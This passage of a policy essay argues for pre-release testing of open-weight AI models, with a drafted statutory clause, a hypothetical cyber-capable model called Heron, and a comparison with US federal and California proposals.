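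It would be safer to let vetted users run the model on the developer's computers and to give copies only to the few whose research requires them. But well-known universities would probably pass the vetting more easily than independent researchers, who are among the people open models are supposed to help.

### A cut-off date

Developers who hear that an exemption may end have a reason to publish early. Legislators have faced the same problem in tax law. In December 1986 the executor of an American estate used a new deduction by buying a company's shares and selling them at a loss to its employee stock plan, which saved the estate about $2.5 million in tax. The IRS announced in January 1987 that it would not allow such deductions, and Congress changed the law in December 1987, with effect from the date the deduction began. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously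 upheld the change.

An AI law could be gentler and fairer by stating in advance which models would be affected if the exemption ended. The new duties would apply to every model published after the day the regulator announced that it was considering ending the exemption. Between the announcement and the decision, developers would not know which rule applied to them, and if the regulator kept the exemption, some would have held back models for nothing.

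A cut-off date reduces the reward for rushing to publish weights before the exemption is withdrawn, but weights published in the rush cannot be recalled, and criminal penalties could not be backdated. Stating in the exemption that nobody may rely on it would help the regulator in court, but the *Regents* case showed that such a statement does not settle the matter.

### Duties that continue

After publication, the developer can retest the model as new tools appear, report misuse it learns of, and publish the checksum of every file it released so that websites can recognise exact copies. A foreign developer can name a representative in the regulator's country to answer the regulator's letters. Websites can ask uploaders which model theirs is based on and delete exact copies when the regulator tells them to.

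A large company can meet these duties easily, but they are fairly burdensome for a small website. They mainly make a dangerous model harder for casual users to find.

A fine may not worry a developer whose model is already public. Losing the exemption for its next model probably would.

### Someone who has to decide

American officials have been considering since August whether to add open models to the review, and the delay does not break any rule.

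In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation "may be needed at that time". It gave nobody the job of deciding when that time had come. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year, according to the Governor of California (2025), but the legislature can ignore them.

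A better provision would name the body that decides on withdrawal, set a deadline that starts when a specified event occurs, and state what happens if the body misses it. The body's leaders could still give in to political pressure and find that the event had not occurred. This would be harder if the law required them to publish the test results and let outsiders sue over a missed deadline. A court can order them to decide, but usually cannot dictate the decision.

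### A model clause

The clause below combines these choices. It assumes a law that requires approval before anyone releases an advanced model but exempts open ones. "The Institute" is a government testing body such as CAISI or UK AISI. "Listed abilities" are those on a short public list set by the legislature, including the ability to break into an ordinary company network with little human help. The numbers are illustrative.

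1. *Exemption.* A developer may publish model weights without approval if it meets the conditions below. This exemption ends after two years unless the legislature renews it.
2. *Screening.* The developer must first run the Institute's free screening test. If the model scores below the published level, the developer may publish it at once. Anyone who makes minor changes to a model that the Institute has reviewed need not repeat the test.
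3. *Notice.* If the model scores at or above that level, the developer must give the Institute access to it 45 days before publishing the weights. Meanwhile, the developer may sell access through its own service and give supervised access to vetted users.
4. *Objection.* The Institute must test the model without its safeguards. It may extend the period once, by 30 days, if the results are unclear. If it finds a listed ability, it may object, and the developer may not publish the weights. If it does not object in time, the developer may publish them. A court must hear any appeal within 30 days, and the Institute must justify its objection.
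5. *Trigger.* Once the Institute finds a listed ability in any model, open or closed, it must announce this and decide within 30 days whether to end the exemption for models at or above the screening level. If it misses the deadline, the exemption is suspended for those models until it decides.
6. *Cut-off.* A decision to end the exemption applies to every such model published after the announcement. Nobody may rely on the exemption for a later publication.
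7. *Continuing duties.* For three years, the developer must retest a reviewed model every six months and report misuse. Websites must delete exact copies within two days of a notice from the Institute. A developer that breaks these rules loses the exemption for its next model.
8. *Release.* The Institute must withdraw its objection if the developer removes the ability or if equally capable weights become public elsewhere.

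Until the trigger ends the exemption, a developer may publish if the Institute doesn't respond, but after that the developer needs the Institute's approval.

### Heron under the clause

Heron's developer finishes training in October and plans to publish the weights in January. The screening test puts Heron above the limit, so the company notifies the Institute on November 1 and opens a paid service the same day.

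In December the testers strip Heron's safeguards and run it against a simulated network, which it breaks into on four of ten attempts. They cannot tell whether it would break into a real network with defenders, so on December 16, the last day of the notice period, the Institute extends the period by 30 days. More tests in January settle the question and the Institute objects, so Heron's weights stay on the company's computers.

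The company appeals and loses in February. By then the Institute has also decided to end the exemption for the strongest open models, so a rival with a similar model needs approval too. In the spring the company retrains Heron with less hacking data, and in June it publishes the weaker version. Meanwhile, hospitals and software companies use the original through the paid service to find flaws in their own systems.

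In September a Chinese company publishes a model as good at hacking as the original Heron. The Institute has to withdraw its objection, and the original weights come out in October, nine months late. The delay has given the government time for repairs but has not stopped the hacking ability from spreading.

### Heron under the August 2026 exemption

Under the American framework, the same company has no reason to submit Heron in November. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reports that the review assesses "advanced cyber capabilities" but that officials have left open models out. Heron has these capabilities, but it is an open model. The company publishes the weights in January, and within weeks other people post versions without safeguards.

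In September, outside testers find that Heron, which 60,000 people already have, can break into company networks. Officials tell the industry they are considering a change. If they take as long as they have since August 2026, they will not have decided by the following January, and the company may have published Heron 2 by then.

By September, the government has these options left in each case:

| | Model clause | August 2026 exemption |
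|---|---|---|
| Heron's weights | Still with the company, until the Chinese release | With about 60,000 people |
| Heron 2 | Needs approval | No review; an export-control letter is possible before release |
| Developer's duties for Heron | Retesting and reports for the version it published | None under the framework |
| Websites | Must delete exact copies on notice | Can refuse a request |
| Next decision | The Institute, by a fixed date | The White House, at a time of its choosing |

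The comparison assumes that the Institute's tests work. If they had missed Heron's ability in December, the company would have published the model in January with the Institute's tacit permission, and the 60,000 copies would exist under both systems. The clause would then help only after publication. The developer's retest in July might reveal the problem two months sooner, websites would have to delete copies, and the discovery would start the 30-day deadline for Heron 2 and its rivals.

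### What Congress and California are considering

The pending bills mostly treat publishing weights as one way of releasing a model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, like California's current law, counts it as deployment. Releasing the weights of a model that customers already use through a service can count as a "substantial modification", and the developer would then have to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks. But it could publish the report "before or when" it releases the weights, so the regulator might have no time to read it beforehand. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no exemption for open models.

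Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, it is now one of three serious proposals, alongside the MONITOR Act and a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden those on transparency, audits and incident reports. A September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws while letting Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

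The SAFE AI Act would do the most before publication, because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them. The secretary of commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, and developers would publish about 18 leading open models in that time.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on November 18 that include safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models (Rubio-Licht (2026), *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, has promised to act quickly on legislation (Newsroom America (2026), *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*). A shutdown order would work on an open model only before release, so lawmakers would have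 to let the state use the power that early. Illinois has passed a requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models (Mintz (2026)), but these could easily miss a model that its developer trains and publishes between audits.

Proposals from outside government differ less than the public argument over them suggests. In Anthropic's July reply, Dario Amodei noted that recent industry proposals, like his own, would test the most capable models whether they were open or closed. The Manhattan Institute wants more American open models, but its plan for scheduled releases also includes independent evaluation. It complains that American releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around, and that the leading laboratories do not open even their old models, partly because they fear distillation. Its schedule would be safer if it fixed the date of each evaluation and let the publication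 date depend on the result.

The companies that signed the Nvidia letter warned against "premature restrictions" but endorsed rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They could accept much of the model clause if a successful attack in a test counts as a demonstration. If they mean harm to actual victims, the rule would always come too late for the model that caused the harm.

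### Objections to testing first

Critics object that a compulsory test before publication is a licence, and for the strongest models they are right. The model clause limits the harm by restricting objections to a public list of abilities, setting short deadlines and requiring the Institute to justify its decisions in court. These limits should also help defend the clause if a judge treats weights as speech. They only partly answer the objection, because after the trigger the developer needs permission and the Institute's silence no longer counts as permission. A regulator that dislikes a company could also delay its decision. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to accept that some models will be published after inconclusive tests.

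The burden on small developers is easier to reduce. Most would run a free screening test and hear nothing more from the regulator. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, so a single set of duties for all open models would suit them poorly.

Badly written rules can still catch small developers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run along with later fine-tuning. On one reading, a start-up that lightly adapted a very large open model would become a "frontier developer" and have to file its own report. Europe's one-third test avoids this. As training gets more efficient, some small companies will build models with listed abilities. Public money can pay for their tests, but they will still lose the 45 days.

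The strongest objection is that the clause does not bind foreign laboratories, including the Chinese ones that publish most of the leading open models. A government can refuse to buy an untested foreign model and can stop local cloud companies and websites from offering it, which gives a developer that wants those customers a reason to take the test. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, so Chinese developers have some concern about the risk. But no American or European clause can stop an attacker from downloading an untested model from a Chinese website.

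Amodei hopes China will agree to global testing. This is plausible for biology but less so for hacking, which governments use against each other. Without such an agreement, an objection to an American model will hold the danger back only while no foreign developer has published an equally capable one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of every American open model in December 2026, so the Institute could expect to make few lasting objections, at least for general ability. An objection would matter most if an American company were about to publish a model clearly stronger than any available abroad.
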